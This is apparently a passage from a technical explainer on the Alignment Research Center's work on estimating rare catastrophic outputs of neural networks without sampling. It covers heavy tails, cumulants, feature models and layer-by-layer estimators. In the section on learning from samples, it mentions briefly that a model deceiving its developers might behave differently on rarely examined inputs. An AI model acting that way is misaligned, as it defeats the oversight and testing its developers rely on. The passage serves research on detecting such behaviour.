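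This roughly matched or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on several random problems, including random logical formulas. It did less well on random permanents, which are sums over all the ways of pairing a matrix's rows with its columns. In all these problems, ARC knew the distribution the remaining steps were drawn from and could work out in advance which information would matter. Neither is guaranteed for the later layers of a trained network.

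### Rotating the coordinates

Rotations make activations easier to round, so they might also help an estimator. QuaRot (2024) builds rotations into an already trained language model, and TurboQuant (2025) applies a random rotation to each vector before rounding it.

A random rotation replaces every coordinate with a weighted sum of all $d$ coordinates, where the weights have magnitudes of roughly $1/\sqrt d$. An outlier of size $A$ adds only about $A/\sqrt d$ to each new coordinate. LLaMA2-13B has 5,120 coordinates, and its two massive activations average about 1,278 and 788 in magnitude. A rotation whose entries are all $\pm 1/\sqrt{5120}$ reduces their combined contribution to about 29 or 7 per coordinate, depending on the signs. The levels of an 8-bit integer can then be about 0.23 apart instead of 10, so a typical value of 0.4 no longer rounds to zero.

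The rotation does nothing for covariance propagation. If $Q$ is the rotation, the means become $Q\mu$, the covariance matrix becomes $Q\Sigma Q^{\top}$, and the next weight matrix becomes $WQ^{\top}$ so that the model still computes the same function. The estimated covariance of the pre-activations is

$$(WQ^{\top})(Q\Sigma Q^{\top})(WQ^{\top})^{\top} = W\Sigma W^{\top},$$

because $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity matrix. The same cancellation occurs for the means and for cumulants of every order. RMSNorm causes no difficulty, since a rotation preserves length and its learned constants can move into the weight matrix first. The estimate of the output is therefore identical, even though every histogram of single coordinates now looks closer to a Gaussian.

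A rotation can make an estimator worse if it tracks variances but drops covariances to save memory. Suppose two independent coordinates have variances of 100 and 2. After a 45-degree rotation, both new coordinates have variance 51 and their covariance is 49. A neuron that reads the second original coordinate has a true variance of $(51 + 51 - 2 \times 49)/2 = 2$, but without the covariance, the estimate is 51.

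A compensated rotation of a finished model changes only how the model represents the function it computes. Training a model so that outliers never form can change the function itself.

### Stable distributions

Another option is to replace the Gaussian with a heavy-tailed family. Stable distributions are natural candidates because a weighted sum of independent variables from one stable family stays in that family. In *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (2024), Petersen and colleagues pass Gaussian or Cauchy distributions through a network. They replace each nonlinear function with its tangent at the center of the distribution, and show that for ReLU this is the best approximation by one common measure of distance between distributions.

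The Cauchy distribution overestimates how often large activations occur, whereas the Gaussian underestimates it. Suppose activations follow a logistic distribution with variance 1, which exceeds six about twice in 100,000 draws. A Cauchy distribution with the same quartiles exceeds six on 3.2% of draws, about 1,700 times too often. It also has no mean, so it cannot be used to calculate an average output. Other stable distributions can have lighter power-law tails, but all except the Gaussian have infinite variance, while activations in a real network have finite variance.

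The tangent also causes a problem for rare events. If a ReLU neuron's pre-activation is centered even slightly below zero, the tangent there is flat, and the approximate neuron outputs zero on every input. The method would then assign a probability of zero to a catastrophe that depends on that neuron switching on. Petersen and colleagues designed the method to measure how uncertainty about one input affects a network's prediction, not to estimate tail probabilities.

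### Sums of independent features

The Alignment Research Center has proposed a more flexible family, in which a layer's activations are a sum of independent features:

$$x = \sum_j a_j v_j .$$

Each $v_j$ is a fixed direction, and each strength $a_j$ has its own distribution, which can be as heavy-tailed as necessary. The model resembles a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as sums of a few features from a long list.

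For a neuron with weights $w$, the pre-activation is $\sum_j a_j\,(w \cdot v_j)$. This is a sum of independent terms, so the earlier formula for the excess kurtosis of a sum applies exactly. The model can represent a spike token as a feature that is usually zero and occasionally enormous, and a topic shared by thousands of coordinates as another feature. It would therefore give the correct excess kurtosis of 91 in the example above if the shared feature is on the list.

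An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns its features from samples, so it has little chance of finding one that matters only on catastrophic inputs. ARC's version derives each layer's features from the model of the previous layer. ARC chooses the features to minimise a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution approximates another. This bound can be calculated without samples, so in principle the bound reflects events too rare to observe.

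In practice, the divergence is an average, and rare events hardly affect it. Suppose a feature is active on one input in a billion, and the fitted model gives it a probability of only $10^{-50}$. The error adds about

$$10^{-9} \times \ln\frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-50}} \approx 10^{-7}$$

to the divergence, which is tiny compared with ordinary fitting errors. ARC gives the example of a "lethality" feature that is almost useless for describing typical activations but important for the probability of a catastrophe. It lists the choice of a better measure as a major open question.

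The features also have to be independent. Quadratic Logit Decomposition allowed heavy tails of any shape but still failed because the two parts of the vector depended on each other. More features would help only if they captured that dependence.

### Tracking some of the higher cumulants

Cumulant propagation can in principle represent any of these distributions if it goes to a high enough order. The obstacle is the number of cumulants. These are approximate figures for one layer 4,096 wide, ignoring constant factors in the amount of arithmetic:

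| | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct cumulants | 11 billion | 12 trillion |
| Memory, at four bytes each | 46 GB | 47 TB |
| Arithmetic, in runs of the layer | 17 million | 69 billion |
| Numbers in the compact form of Wu and colleagues | 17 million | 69 billion |
| Arithmetic with the compact form, in runs of the layer | 4,096 | 17 million |

The compact form makes third-order cumulants practical to compute in a random MLP. But that form starts from Gaussian inputs, whose third-order cumulants are all zero, and the cumulants of real text may not have a compact form. In a language model, the estimator must also track cumulants between positions. For 1,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{19}$ distinct third-order cumulants per layer.

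Even with unlimited memory, it would be unclear which order to stop at. In wide random networks, each extra order reduces the squared error by about a factor of the width, so it makes sense to keep the lowest orders. But a spike's cumulants grow with order, even after each is divided by the matching power of the standard deviation. If a coordinate equals 1,000 on one token in 2,048 and zero otherwise, the third of these scaled cumulants is about 45, the fourth about 2,000 and the sixth about 4 million. An estimator that stops at the fourth order therefore leaves out much larger cumulants than it keeps.

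ARC expects particular higher-order deviations to matter more in trained networks, so in May 2026 it suggested giving the estimator "advice", extra information about which deviations to track. A second algorithm would update the advice after every training step so that it describes the current weights.

Good advice could be very short. If one heavy-tailed feature lies along a direction $v$, its contribution to the third-order cumulants is

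$$\kappa(x_a, x_b, x_c) = c\,v_a v_b v_c ,$$

where $c$ is the third cumulant of the feature's strength. The direction and the constant take 4,097 numbers, compared with 11 billion for the full table. Advice of this kind would amount to a list of independent features, so the two proposals may turn out to be closely related.

### Splitting the weights into structure and noise

In a related approach, Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part, which training selected to give low loss, plus a random part. They borrow the idea from Terence Tao's work on structure and randomness in mathematics.

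The simplest case is a weight matrix $W = R + s\,u v^{\top}$, where $R$ looks random and the other term responds to one direction $v$. The pre-activation of neuron $i$ is then

$$z_i = \sum_j R_{ij}x_j + s\,u_i\,(v \cdot x).$$

A Gaussian is a reasonable model for the first sum if the input vectors have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular. The second part depends on a single number, $v \cdot x$, so the estimator could track its whole distribution, including any heavy tail. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, describing the structure takes 8,193 numbers and leaves about 16.8 million weights to treat as noise.

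Some evidence suggests that real weights divide this way. Thamm and colleagues found that most singular values in trained image networks behave like those of a random matrix, and a super weight is structure that consists of one number. But the remainder only has to pass a particular test for randomness, so it could still contain patterns that matter. Structure may also span several layers, which no split of a single matrix would show.

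ARC describes the general version as compression. The advice would specify a structured distribution over weights from which the trained weights look like a typical draw, so that methods for random networks could apply again. ARC warns that this doesn't quite work as stated, because if a model began by computing a hard-to-reverse function of its own weights, the structure might be in the result and invisible in the weights.

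The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) uses AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, to show why the shortest description is not enough. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely determine AlphaZero's weights, but recovering the weights from these requires repeating the training. Useful advice might therefore also need longer descriptions that take less time to run.

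The same overview explains why ARC wants to build the advice during training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights could hide structure that well, then in the worst case nobody could feasibly find it by studying the finished model. An algorithm that ran alongside training could record each piece of structure as it appeared.

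The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) goal in *Competing with sampling* (2025) is an algorithm that uses the explanation, or advice, to make estimates. ARC does not expect people to be able to read the advice, and it contrasts this goal with the partial human understanding that most interpretability research seeks.

### What may an estimator learn from samples?

ARC's standard for a mechanistic estimate would rule out some of the convenient repairs. The estimate must not rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour, either in the whole model or in any part of it. Measuring a massive activation on 100 texts and treating the average as a constant breaks that rule. The average may be a good approximation for everyday text, but a model that deceives its developers could behave differently on the inputs that matter.

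An estimator may use samples to learn about the inputs, since nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people ask for homework help. ARC justifies this by arguing that training has optimised the model's parameters, possibly in ways that mislead us, while nothing has similarly optimised the world that produces the data, unless someone has tampered with it.

ARC considers an input that follows a Gaussian with known variance but unknown mean. An estimator can use $T$ samples to estimate the mean, then calculate the answer from the fitted Gaussian. Its squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, as it does for plain sampling, but with a smaller constant. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the task is to estimate how often the input exceeds a threshold. The fitted Gaussian's squared error is about 69 times smaller than that of sampling at a threshold of 3, and about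 27 million times smaller at a threshold of 6.

Heavy tails can eliminate this advantage. If the input follows a logistic distribution, the fitted Gaussian greatly underestimates the chance of exceeding 6, and more samples will not correct the error. For rare events, the choice of distribution family can matter more than the amount of data.

### What a layer-by-layer model forgets

All the methods above summarise one layer, use the summary to predict the next layer, and then discard the summary. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center argues that this approach is "fundamentally flawed", even though the center developed several of the methods.

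Its example is a two-layer network. Let $h$ be a function that outputs 1 on half of all inputs, in a pattern too complicated for the estimator to detect. The first layer keeps the input $x$ and adds $y = h(x)$. The second layer calculates $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the result equals $y$. Both layers apply $h$ to the same $x$, so the network always outputs 1.

After the first layer, the estimator correctly gives $y$ a probability of 0.5 of being 1, but it cannot detect how $y$ depends on $x$, so it models $y$ as an independent coin flip. In the second layer, it treats the new value of $h(x)$ as another independent coin flip. Two such flips agree half the time, so the estimate is 0.5, but the true value is 1.

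Modeling the tails more accurately would not help, because the estimator already uses the exact individual distributions of $x$ and $y$. Its error comes entirely from how it treats the relation between $x$ and $y$.

A smaller version shows why low-order cumulants can miss such a relation. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let $y = x_1x_2x_3$. Any three of the four variables are independent, so every second- or third-order cumulant mixing different variables is zero. The fourth-order cumulant of all four variables is 1. If $y$ were the product of 100 such inputs, the lowest-order cumulant to show the connection would have order 101. No estimator could track every cumulant of that order, but one line of advice could describe the product.

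A trained transformer may contain less extreme cases. An early block writes a massive activation and a late block cancels it. Suppose the activation is 1,000 on one token in 2,048, and an estimator treats the two updates as independent even though they fall on the same tokens. It would predict a remainder with a standard deviation of about 31, when the true remainder is zero. Covariance propagation would preserve at least part of the correlation between the updates, but nobody has measured how much.

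ARC suggests noticing that both layers perform the same calculation and modeling $h(x)$ as one coin flip that both share. This requires a model of all the layers together, which leads to a second problem. Suppose a function has $N$ possible inputs. With probability one half it outputs 0 on all of them, and otherwise it outputs 1 on exactly one of them. If nobody can feasibly tell which is true, a sensible estimate of how often it outputs 1 is $1/(2N)$.

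A model restricted to activations that real inputs can produce cannot give this answer. It can assign a positive probability to an output of 1 only if some input produces that output, so unless such an input is known, it has to assign zero. Allowing impossible combinations of activations is also risky, because a network might check its own activations for consistency, and the estimator would then predict failures that never happen. ARC suggests working directly with quantities such as moments, without requiring that any actual distribution has them.

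### How far the work on trained networks has got

ARC's plan has become more specific and considerably more ambitious since it described these problems. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that an explanation of limited size could include only some facts about a network, and that nobody knew how to choose them. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the new plan avoids this choice. Under that plan, a single explanation about as large as the network would cover all the structure that training creates, and the estimator would use its computing budget to work out the unstructured details.

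The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not shown that such explanations can be found. In its June 2026 overview, ARC says that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". The overview was still ARC's most recent listed post in late September.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who rejoined ARC as executive director in 2026, thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist. He gives a less than even chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks, and about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
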